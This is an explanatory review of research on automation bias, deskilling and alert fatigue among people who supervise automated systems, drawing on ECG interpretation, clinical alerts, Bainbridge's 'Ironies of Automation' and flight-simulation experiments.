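# Automation Bias, Deskilling and Alert Fatigue: How Operators Actually Work with Automated Systems

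## Operator roles on paper and three tendencies in practice

A person who supervises an automated system has the formal power to approve its output, to watch it and step in, or to take over when it fails. Pilots supervise autopilots, nurses supervise patient monitors, drivers supervise driving software, and office staff check scores and recommendations. Researchers have described three tendencies that can make operators' behaviour differ from their formal role. Operators accept the machine's output too readily (automation bias), lose skills that the machine has taken over (deskilling), and respond less to warnings that come too often (alert fatigue).

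An everyday example is the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Many ECG machines print a suggested diagnosis with the trace, and the physician's job is to read the trace and confirm or correct the diagnosis. Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, had experts re-read adult ECGs from primary care in one Swedish region, recorded in the first half of 2016, on which the computer had printed "atrial fibrillation" or "atrial flutter", two abnormal heart rhythms. Thulesius, Lindow and colleagues (2020) reported in *Digital medicine and e-health in primary care* that there were 988 of these ECGs. The computer was wrong on 89, and the physician did not correct the error on 36 of them.

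The count does not show why those 36 errors went uncorrected. One physician may have trusted the printout and barely glanced at the trace. Another may have read the trace, disagreed with the computer, and deferred to it anyway. A third may never have learned to recognise the rhythm, or may have had a waiting room full of patients. The computer was right on 899 of the 988 readings, so a physician who signed all of them unseen would have been correct 91% of the time.

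In *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, physicians changed about 30% of the automated readings of 159,630 ECGs. Those with under 15 years' experience changed 24.7%, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, and those with over 36 years changed 28.4%. These rates do not show how many of the changes were correct, but they do show that physicians in that setting did not accept every reading without review.

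### The formal roles and what they assume

A formal operator role is what rules, law or a job description require a person to do with an automated system. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sorts these roles by whether the system could have produced its output without the person. A human is *in the loop* when the system acts only after the person contributes, as when a physician must confirm an ECG reading. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by default but the person can prevent, change or override what it does, as when a safety operator watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard. The paper compares the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

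The two roles can differ very little in practice. On an older scale of automation levels that Baum and Laux discuss, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves, while at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto and then goes ahead. Doing nothing therefore blocks the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6. But an operator who clicks "approve" without reading gets the same result as one who lets the veto window run out. Baum and Laux still count a mandatory sign-off as in the loop, however routine it has become, but they deny that it amounts to oversight, which they say requires someone prepared and able to intervene.

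Approval assumes that the operator can focus briefly on each case, has the skill to judge it without relying on the machine's answer, and has enough time to do so. As volume rises, time is the first of these to run short. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes in-the-loop control as the strongest and slowest kind of control, which decays into rubber-stamping when there are many cases to process.

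Monitoring assumes steady attention to a process that mostly runs well and that the person is not shaping, which is harder to maintain. Baum and Laux argue that moving someone from approval to monitoring does not lighten the mental work and may make effective oversight more difficult. The person monitoring must also have time to act between the first sign of trouble and the harm. A car's automatic emergency braking leaves no such time, so the most a person can do is adjust the settings beforehand. People who review logs every week can likewise influence only later decisions. Some writers treat this more distant supervision as a separate category, "over the loop".

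A *fallback operator* takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of what it can handle. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call this handover and say that the operator needs enough awareness of the situation to take control safely. For this to work, the operator must also still be able to do the whole task, perhaps after months of not doing it, and have time to work out what is going on.

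One person often holds several roles. In an example from Baum and Laux, a driver must confirm each lane change (in the loop), while the car picks its own route unless the driver objects (on the loop). *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where the human prevents harm; to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises action; and to machine learning, where the human supplies feedback for training. A job description that uses the phrase may therefore leave unclear which of these the operator should do.

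### Automation bias, complacency and justified trust

Automation bias is giving an automated output more weight than the available evidence warrants. It produces two kinds of error. In a *commission error*, the operator follows a wrong recommendation, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because an automated checklist said to. In an *omission error*, the operator misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a pilot overlooks a drift in altitude because no warning sounded. Mistakes by ECG software can lead to both. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* compared the automatic readings of 526 patients' ECGs with a careful manual analysis and found about 39% of the readings wrong. More than half of the misread ECGs had a missed finding and more than half had a false one, so some had both.

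*Complacency* is checking a system less often than its reliability and the stakes justify. It is a habit, so it can exist for years while the machine works perfectly. Automation bias occurs only in particular cases, when there is evidence against the system's output. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) makes such evidence part of the concept. A pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction may be biased if the instruments visibly disagree, but not if nothing contradicts the instruction. For bias to be present, someone with the expertise of the role must also be able to recognise the conflict with reasonable effort.

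They then divide automation bias into a *weak* form, in which the operator does not consult the contrary evidence, and a *strong* form, in which the operator has attended to it and follows the machine anyway. Their example of the weak form is an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. Wrong advice raised commission errors by 65.8% in the simpler scenarios, compared with no advice, partly because students looked up less of the information that would have exposed the mistake. Their example of the strong form is a study of 28 pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts replaced their own assessment with the AI's, which improved the answer 29 times and made a correct one wrong 38 times.

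Jovchevski and colleagues count the second case as bias, despite the objection that an unsure expert who has seen the system do well may be reasonable to defer. They argue that calibration depends on how well trust matches the system's actual performance, whatever the operator's confidence. In their example, a loan officer knows that the scoring system has seen few applicants with irregular incomes, yet accepts its high-risk label for such an applicant. Low self-confidence does not remove the officer's specific reason to distrust that label.

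The loan officer is a convincing case. The pathologists are a weaker one, because the same willingness to defer produced both the 29 improvements and the 38 losses, which can be told apart only in hindsight. Calling the 38 biased requires showing that deferring was a bad policy overall, and a margin of nine cases is little evidence of that. The distinction is still useful because the two forms are detected differently. A record of which screens a person opened can reveal weak bias, but strong bias can be detected only if somebody wrote down the person's own judgement before the advice appeared.

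The general standard is *appropriate reliance*, which means following the system when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers measuring it have to count the good outputs that people reject as well as the bad ones they accept. Some people rely too little on algorithms, discounting advice from one that outperforms them. Researchers call this algorithm aversion.

Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude errors that come from an unreasonable workload, a lack of time to verify, or institutional pressure. For example, a physician may follow the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that guides prescribing, without trusting it, for fear of being flagged as an overprescriber. The exclusion is fair when assigning blame, but it complicates measurement because most records of wrong acceptances do not show whether the operator was trusting, hurried or afraid. In all three cases, the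 formal approval did not work as the check it was meant to be.

### Deskilling and never having learned

Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice after automation takes over the task. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, separate it from "upskilling inhibition", where trainees never acquire the ability because the machine does the work they would have learned from. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls upskilling inhibition never-skilling and adds mis-skilling, in which people learn the machine's errors as fact.

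Conversations about ECGs easily confuse deskilling with never-skilling. Clinicians interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* feared that doctors would "stop practising interpretation", which is deskilling. They also worried about juniors who grow up with the software, which is mostly a concern about never-skilling. Researchers need different data to identify each. To show deskilling, they must measure the same people's *unassisted performance*, meaning how well they do the task with the automation off, at least twice. If a researcher finds only that younger doctors read ECGs worse than older ones, training or inexperience could explain the gap.

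It is also unsettled whether over-reliance causes deskilling or results from it, and the papers that Natali and colleagues reviewed are divided. Both could be true, since a physician who reads fewer traces gets worse at reading them and then has more reason to rely on the printout. A lost skill matters only where a role still depends on it. A fallback operator's role plainly does, and so does an approver's, because an approver cannot check a reading without being able to make one.

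### Alert fatigue and correct dismissal

An *alert* is any warning that a system sends to a person. An *alarm* is an alert that sounds or comes from a monitor. People have alert fatigue when they respond less to alerts because they receive many, most of them false or unimportant. The literature uses the term more loosely. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found that many did not fully define alarm fatigue. Its working definition includes sensory overload and emotional strain as well as reduced response. Of the 27 measures of alarm fatigue it found, 16 were questionnaires or scales, so much of this literature records how tired of alarms people feel rather than how often they fail to act.

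Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, describe two mechanisms that could produce the fall. One is cognitive overload, where people lack the time or mental capacity to pick out the alerts that matter. The other is desensitisation, where people respond less to a given alert as it is repeated. Cutting uninformative alerts should help with overload, while changing how an old alert looks might help with desensitisation.

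Dismissing an alert or rejecting a recommendation is an *override*, and an override can be correct. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of prescribing alerts. Clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of the alerts, and reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of those overrides appropriate. Because that range is so wide, a high override rate alone is not evidence of fatigue. How often overrides are correct depends heavily on the *positive predictive value*, the share of alerts that are true. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, assessed 382 medication alerts and found that 28, or 7.3%, were clinically relevant. A physician who dismissed all 382 unread would have been right about 93% of the time but would have missed the 28 relevant alerts.

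Fatigue therefore shows in how clinicians respond to alerts that deserve a response. Clinicians in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* described losing trust after too many false positives, until users override most alerts whether or not they are appropriate. One participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said instead that the hospital's alerts had never been good enough to rely on, "so there's no fatigue involved there". Clinicians in both situations might dismiss the same number of alerts, but only those who lost trust have changed how they respond.

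*Compliance* is acting on a system's warning, and *reliance* is doing nothing when the system gives none. Alert fatigue lowers compliance, and too much reliance leads to omission errors.

### The claim in a form that evidence could refute

The claim under test is that these three tendencies shape what operators do more than their formal roles do. Put that loosely, almost any accident would seem to confirm it. A stricter version has two halves:

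- With the role held fixed, changes in conditions such as the system's reliability, the workload and the alert rate should change behaviour greatly.
- With conditions held fixed, a change of role should change behaviour little.

The claim predicts that the share of a system's errors that people let through will differ a lot between conditions for the same role, but only a little between roles under the same conditions. Suppose that approvers let through 20% of errors on a quiet day and 50% on a busy one. If monitors let through 48% on the same busy day, the result is consistent with the claim. If they let through 15%, the claim fails in that setting, because role made more difference than workload did.

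The comparison between roles and conditions can mislead. Choosing extreme conditions can exaggerate their influence, so the range has to resemble what operators meet at work. Roles and conditions also tend to vary together, which makes their effects hard to separate. For example, a person who approves every case handles more decisions per hour than one who watches for exceptions. Operators should check less when a system becomes more reliable, so a large response to conditions supports the claim only if it exceeds what the change in conditions justified or results from a skill the operator has lost.

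Experiments that assign reliability, workload or alert rate at random test the first half most cleanly. Tests with the automation switched off can show whether long exposure has eroded a skill. Records from working systems cover far more decisions but leave room for other explanations. Ancker and colleagues, for example, analysed alerts sent to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who could accept or dismiss them. Each additional reminder per patient visit was associated with a 30% drop in the likelihood of accepting one. The claim would predict that result, but not the finding that the number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Clinicians who get more reminders may also have sicker patients, which the analysis could adjust for only in part.

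Testing the second half requires studies that put comparable people in different roles with the same system and the same cases. Accident reports can show in detail what the operator's role required and what the operator did, but they cannot settle either half, because investigators start from failures and seldom know how often people in the same role and conditions caught the problem in time.

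## What theory predicts about people who monitor machines

The concern that people cannot do the tasks automation leaves to them predates most of the automated systems now in use. In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can increase the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Later theories of attention, warnings, and the time and effort of checking add detail to parts of her argument, and some conflict with it.

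### Bainbridge's ironies

The argument starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. The remaining work is usually monitoring the automatic system and taking over, or calling someone more experienced, when it does not work correctly.

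Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly in a few actions, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially the finer points of timing, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may have become a novice again. They also struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy last adjustment. Something has usually gone wrong by the time operators take over, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than average.

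Diagnosing a fault requires knowledge, which people retrieve less well the less they use it. Bainbridge added that this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback, and that people taught it in a classroom without practical exercises will not remember much of it. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of 1983. Bainbridge suspected that these plants depended on skills the next generation would never acquire, a problem medical writers now call never-skilling.

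The operator also lacks current information about the process, which training cannot supply. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A monitor who must act at once has not had that time, so even a skilled one has to decide with minimal information.

A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than a person, then asks a person to monitor whether it is doing the job well. When a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. The controller may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

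Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in operator training. This leads to the testable prediction that operators should get worse at taking over from a system as it becomes more reliable, unless training replaces the lost practice.

The paper is short and relies mostly on general findings about skill and memory, with few measurements of operators at work. Bainbridge also limits the argument to cases where a person needs to take over and has time to do so. A plant can shut itself down if that is simple and cheap, and only an automatic response is fast enough when a failure unfolds within seconds. Operators also do not always drift towards letting the machine run. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the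 process to manual.

The argument only partly supports the claim that conditions outweigh formal roles. It implies that writing "takes over in an emergency" into a job description does not give anyone the means to do so. But it also implies that a different role would help, and Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. On this account, the role partly creates the conditions, because it determines how much practice a person gets. An experiment that compares roles over a single afternoon would miss this effect, which takes months to build up.

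*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) extends the argument to office work with generative AI, where the job shifts from producing content to evaluating and verifying it. The argument fits office work imperfectly because someone reviewing a draft report usually has time to stop and think, unlike a plant operator facing a runaway reaction. Bainbridge noted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure.

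### Detection falls with time on watch

Bainbridge's case against pure monitoring rested on the *vigilance decrement*, in which people become less likely to detect a rare signal the longer they watch for it. Norman Mackworth first showed the effect in laboratory studies from 1948 onwards, using brief targets, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025). Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can monitor effectively for only about half an hour, and called monitoring for unlikely faults "humanly impossible".

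The vigilance decrement is one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, according to Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) in *Advances in vigilance research*, but its size and onset vary. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* notes that the decline can begin within five minutes, but reports only modest effects on how people responded in its own task. Observers had more mental lapses and leaned more towards guessing "no signal", and these changes partly cancelled out.

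Psychologists still disagree about why vigilance declines. Overload theories hold that watching for something hard to see drains a limited mental resource faster than it can recover. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites experiments in which performance declined more steeply on harder tasks, and *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* describes greater declines on tasks that also taxed working memory. Underload theories hold that the task is so undemanding that people respond automatically and their minds wander. An employer should make the signals easier to judge if the cause is overload, but give the operator more to do if it is underload.

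Unlike complacency, which depends on how the operator regards the system, the vigilance decrement can occur without any trust in a machine. A person watching a blank radar screen with no automation behind it can show the decrement within one session.

### Attention as the link between complacency and bias

Researchers had usually treated complacency and automation bias as separate problems. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the studies of the two in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and proposed a single model of both, based on attention.

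An operator with several tasks has to divide attention among them. An automated task that has gone well for weeks seems to need little attention, while a neglected manual task soon goes visibly wrong. The operator therefore gives priority to the manual tasks and checks the raw information behind the automation less often. This leads to omission errors when the system fails to report a fault, and to commission errors when its recommendation is wrong. As long as the system works, checking less often has no bad consequences, so the operator's experience provides no reason to check more.

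This account predicts complacency mainly when manual tasks compete with the automated one, and Parasuraman and Manzey found it under those conditions. They also concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions had not prevented it. A formal role is largely an instruction, so if telling people to verify does not change where they look, putting it in their job description is unlikely to do much either.

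The attention account has gaps. It explains the weak form of automation bias better than the strong form, because in the strong form the operator weighs the contrary evidence and still follows the machine. Its prediction about workload also conflicts with a 1972 comment by H. W. Sinaiko, quoted by Bainbridge, that people let the computer do most of the work when loads were light and "much more often stepped in" when loads were heavy. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reproduces several standard findings with a simulated learning network, including the benefit of handing control back to the operator from time to time. These findings therefore do not by themselves identify attention as the cause.

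### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Automatic alerts can help people who cannot watch reliably for rare events, but most of the alerts may be false even when the system is fairly accurate. Suppose a system screens 1,000 cases, of which 10 (1%) are true events. Its *sensitivity*, the share of true events it flags, is 90%. Its *specificity*, the share of harmless cases it does not flag, is also 90%. The system flags 9 of the 10 true events and 99 of the 990 harmless cases. Its *positive predictive value*, the share of its alerts that are true, is therefore 9 out of 108, or about 8%.

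In general, the positive predictive value is

sensitivity × base rate ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)],

where the *base rate* is the share of all cases that are true events. Changing one number at a time shows what drives the result:

| Base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts per 1,000 cases | False alerts per 1,000 cases | Positive predictive value |
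|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 90% | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 9.9 | 99 | 9% |
| 1% | 90% | 99% | 9 | 9.9 | 48% |
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 450 | 50 | 90% |

Making the system more sensitive barely reduces the share of alerts that are false, because false alerts come from harmless cases, which vastly outnumber the events. Designers who worry more about missed events than false alerts also tend to set the alert threshold low, which produces more false alerts.

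An alert that is wrong eleven times out of twelve can still be useful. The system reduces the number of cases a person must examine to find each true event from 100 to 12, although it misses one event in ten. An 8% chance of a real event justifies the effort of responding to a possible cardiac arrest, but may not for a minor drug interaction.

### Compliance, reliance and the two kinds of system error

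Joachim Meyer distinguishes compliance (acting when the system warns) from reliance (doing nothing while it is silent). In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer worked out that an ideal operator's compliance should depend only on the positive predictive value, the share of warnings that are correct, and reliance only on the *negative predictive value*, the share of silences that are correct. False alarms should therefore reduce compliance, the "cry wolf" effect, and missed events should reduce reliance.

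In the example, the system is silent on 892 cases and wrong about one of them, so its negative predictive value is 99.9%. An ideal operator would be sceptical of its alerts and would trust its silence almost completely. This operator would therefore dismiss many alerts and commit an omission error on the one event the system missed. An observer might diagnose alert fatigue and complacency, although both behaviours follow from the system's record.

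Real operators do not keep the two responses so separate. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave students an aid prone to false alarms, and the students apparently kept checking the gauge it monitored even while it was silent. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, likewise found no reliance when a quarter of the warnings were false, although the system was right 90% of the time when it stayed silent. Misses reduced only reliance. People seem to treat a false alarm as evidence that the whole system is poor.

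Such a spillover would protect operators from some omission errors but slow them down. It may not carry over to everyday systems, because true events made up half the trials in both experiments and most of the warnings were true, far more than the 8% above. People can also adjust too little. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students kept responding to invalid warnings throughout the experiment.

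### The cost of catching an error

Approvers face a similar calculation. Suppose an aid errs in 2% of cases and a reviewer who checks its output catches half of the errors. One hundred checks cover two errors and catch one. If each check takes three minutes, the organisation spends 300 minutes, or five hours, for each error caught. In general,

minutes per caught error = minutes per check ÷ (error rate × catch rate).

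If the aid's error rate falls to 0.2%, catching one error takes 50 hours of review. Reviewers also make mistakes, and if the reviewer wrongly overturns one of the 98 correct outputs, the 100 checks leave the number of errors unchanged.

On these figures, deferring to an accurate aid looks sensible. At $60 an hour, a reviewer's time costs $300 for each error caught, which is a waste if the typical error costs $40 to correct later. Much of what researchers record as over-acceptance could be people sensibly avoiding this waste. Wiczorek and colleagues provide some evidence for the objection. In all four versions of their experiment, participants who combined their own judgement with the system's cue deferred too little and did worse than if they had simply followed the cue.

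By definition, a reviewer who skips a check is not complacent if the check's expected benefit would not justify the time and effort. To show complacency, a researcher has to establish how much checking was justified, which cannot be done by counting the errors the reviewer accepted.

### When deference stops being rational

High stakes can reverse the calculation, since $300 is a low price for preventing a fatal dose. But the reviewer deciding whether to check may not feel those stakes, because the reviewer spends the three minutes while a patient or loan applicant suffers the error. Skipping the check can therefore be rational for the reviewer even though it is bad for everyone else.

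An average error rate is also misleading when errors cluster. Suppose 1,000 cases contain 20 errors, 16 of them among 100 unusual cases. Checking those 100 catches 8 errors and takes under 38 minutes per error caught. Checking the other 900 catches 2 and takes more than 22 hours per error caught. Rational deference here means accepting the aid's output on ordinary cases and checking the unusual ones, such as the loan applicant with an irregular income. A reviewer who accepts everything because the aid is "98% accurate" has applied the average to cases where it does not hold. The reviewer may also catch a smaller share of the errors in unusual cases, which would reduce the advantage of checking them.

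Errors can also cluster in time. A faulty software update might raise the error rate from 2% to 30% overnight. Someone who has stopped checking cannot discover this and continues to defer based on the old rate. Someone who checks one case in twenty and catches half of the errors in those cases would catch the first error after roughly 130 cases, on average. Occasional checks therefore help the reviewer judge whether deference is still justified, in addition to catching individual errors.

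The objection is weakest where an organisation has appointed the reviewer as a safeguard. A reviewer adds protection only by sometimes disagreeing with the machine for good reason. If the reviewer always defers, managers, regulators and the public may still take more risk because they believe someone is checking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2022 survey by Ben Green of 41 government policies that require human oversight of algorithms. Green concluded that people largely cannot do the oversight these policies assign them, and that the policies can legitimise flawed systems.

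Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, use a mathematical model to show how a safeguard can decay even when everyone behaves rationally. In the model, an organisation uses an automated checker and decides how much to spend on maintaining its staff's own ability to find errors. The organisation foresees that skills will fade, and in the main version it bears the full loss from every missed error.

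The model measures the ability to tell errors from sound work by *d′* ("d-prime"), a standard index that combines the detection rate with the false-alarm rate. Each independent source of evidence adds to the square of d′. In one case, human skill adds 2.46, the checker 6.25, and evidence available to untrained people 0.25. At a 5% false-alarm rate, people and the checker together detect 91.1% of errors, while people alone detect 50.0%. One more unit of human skill would raise detection by about 2 percentage points while the checker works, but by about 11 points when it is down. A better checker makes extra skill less useful on ordinary days, and the organisation spends less on skill.

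Gan and Gan then simulate organisations with checkers of different quality through a long stretch without failures. With the least informative checker, the organisation detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With the most informative one, the organisation keeps no routine practice, and detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works but only 21.5% when it first fails. It starts rebuilding practice at once, and the gap narrows to 6 percentage points after ten periods.

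The organisation with the best checker has still made the cheaper choice overall. Averaged over working and failed periods, it misses 8.8% of errors, against 15.0% for the organisation with the worst checker. This supports the rational-deference objection for anyone who wants the lowest expected cost. A regulator who requires a human reviewer may have a different aim, such as guaranteeing that people can detect at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails. In the simulation, meeting that minimum costs the organisation with the best checker about 15% more than its cheapest plan. An organisation that bears only 30% of the harm from errors has even less reason to meet it. With the middling checker, the share of errors such an organisation detects when the checker fails drops from 50% to 23%.

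Retraining after a failure comes too late to help with the first decisions. Gan and Gan give an example in which staff lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To keep their skill at or above the required level throughout, staff must start about 37% above it. Practice gained during the failure itself, or outside help that arrives sooner, would reduce that margin.

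These results come from a simulation with chosen parameters, and the central one depends on skill and the checker being substitutes. Some tools make expert interpretation more valuable, and improving such a tool could give an organisation more reason to keep its experts. The model still shows that an organisation can end up with weak human backup even when everyone in it calculates correctly, so weak backup alone does not prove complacency.

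### How the three tendencies could feed one another

Over-acceptance and deskilling could reinforce each other, as with the physician who reads fewer ECG traces and then relies more on the printout. Research on skill retention cited by Gan and Gan finds that unused skills decay, and that cognitive skills decay faster than physical ones. Finding out whether people lose skill while working with a particular aid requires testing them with it switched off. If they do, checking takes longer for each error caught. When the catch rate in the earlier example falls from a half to a quarter, that time rises from 300 minutes to 600. The reviewer then has a stronger reason to defer to the aid, and so practises even less.

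That last step, from weaker skill back to more deference, is only a prediction. It assumes that people notice their own decline. Someone who does not notice would check as often as before but catch fewer errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists over-trust and skill atrophy as effects of continued use, but both could result from that use without either causing the other.

Alerts could enter the loop because people are poor at watching for rare faults, so designers add alerts to help them. Most of these alerts are false because the faults are rare, and operators come to respond to them less. The high share of false alerts follows from base rates, and laboratory studies of compliance give some support to the claim that operators respond less. The claim that operators at work respond even less than the alerts warrant is still a prediction.

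Deskilling might worsen alert fatigue too. An operator who can no longer tell true alerts from false ones has to treat them all alike, and when only 8% of alerts are true, that will often mean dismissing them. This link is also only a prediction, and the same loss of skill could instead make a cautious operator obey every alert.

Some links could run in the opposite direction. If false alarms make people stop assuming that no alarm means no problem, they will go back to checking the raw information, which should reduce omission errors and keep some skills in use. Bainbridge observed that operators who deal with frequent alarms throughout the day get a lot of experience controlling the process and thinking about it. That benefit probably depends on what a person has to do in response to the alarm. A plant operator who has to find the cause and adjust a valve practises the skills needed to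 take over from the system, but a physician who closes a prescribing alert with one click gets no such practice.

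## Laboratory experiments on monitoring and automated advice

Laboratory experiments can test some of these predictions because the experimenter decides when the automation fails and which participants use which version. The best-known ones date from the 1990s and used simulated flight tasks. Later experiments studied alarms and, more recently, advice from AI systems.

### Steady and changing reliability

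In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) produced the first experimental evidence that complacency affects how well people perform. Forty people flew a simulation on a desktop computer in four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

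After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using one whose reliability changed. Some people in the constant condition had a routine that was always poor, so high accuracy alone does not explain the result. Regular drops in reliability may remind people to keep checking.

When monitoring was the only task, the effect disappeared, and people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. This fits the theory that complacency arises when other tasks compete for attention, but it is not an independent test, because Parasuraman helped develop that theory years later, when he already knew these results. The efficient detection fits poorly with Bainbridge's view that people cannot monitor for rare faults, although failures in this experiment were not rare.

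A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera qualifies the earlier finding about single tasks. It found automation bias in people doing only one task and linked the bias more closely to mental load than to the number of tasks, so one difficult task can have the same effect as several easy ones.

Participants' role stayed the same throughout the experiment, but the pattern of the automation's reliability changed how many failures they caught. The experiment does not show how much checking would have been best. Someone with two other tasks may reasonably check a third task less often.

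### The same events with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) compared people who had an imperfect aid with people who had none. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty undergraduates each completed eight trials of just over eight minutes, in which they used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed points on a map, and responded when any of four gauges entered a red zone.

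Half of the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, missed six, and gave a wrong instruction on six. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail in both ways, but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

On average, students with the aid failed to respond to 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Only one student followed none of them, and 46% followed five or six.

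The aid still improved overall performance:

| What the aid did | Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced the event correctly | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 | +11.2 |
| Missed the event | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 | −2.3 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 | −3.9 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 | +5.0 |

The 6.0 in the third row follows from Skitka's totals, since students without the aid received no wrong instructions. On the six missed events, any response counted as noticing the event, even pressing the wrong button. This helps explain why the unaided group scored nearly perfectly on those events but answered only 82% of the 88 ordinary events correctly.

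Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the experiment as a warning about modern cockpits, because the aided students did much worse when the aid failed. The table supports that concern only where failures are frequent or unusually harmful. With the aid, students made about 0.13 more correct responses per event when it announced the event correctly, and about 0.52 fewer when it failed. If people behaved the same way at any failure rate, the aid would stop helping once about one event in five was a failure. At one failure per hundred events, it would help considerably unless that failure was catastrophic.

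These students followed many wrong instructions even though they underrated the aid. On average, they estimated that it announced 81% of events and gave correct instructions 82% of the time, when the true figure for both was 94%.

Trust in the aid still seems to have been related to errors. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds, with correlations of −0.35 for omissions and −0.44 for commissions. Those who said it let them off-load responsibility made more, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.66. But students answered these questions after the task, so low trust may not have caused the better performance. A student who checked the gauges carefully would make fewer errors and also notice more of the aid's mistakes.

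Skitka found the same pattern among 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. They averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of a possible six of each. Neither experiment recorded whether students who followed a wrong instruction had first looked at the gauges, so the errors could be either weak or strong automation bias.

### Pilots and a false fire warning

Student volunteers may be careless in ways that professionals are not, so *Automation bias*, a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested pilots of aircraft with electronic cockpit displays. The pilots flew simulated flights in which they could make both omission and commission errors.

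In one event, an automated message falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of a fire. According to Aviation Today, nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, while *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that all of them did.

Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, recalls that pilots justified shutting down the engine by "remembering" several indicators that confirmed the fire. None of those indicators had been present. Mosier calls this phantom memory, and found it again in a study published in 2001. The shutdown could be a sensible precaution even without confirmation, since an airliner can fly with one engine off and a real fire can destroy it, but the pilots did not explain their decision that way.

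Mosier suggests that experience can lead pilots to see what they expect to see. If that happened while they were checking, requiring them to check would not have been enough. Alternatively, they may not have looked, and may have filled in the missing indicators from memory when asked to explain themselves. Their recollections after the flight cannot show which happened, but a recording of where each pilot looked could help.

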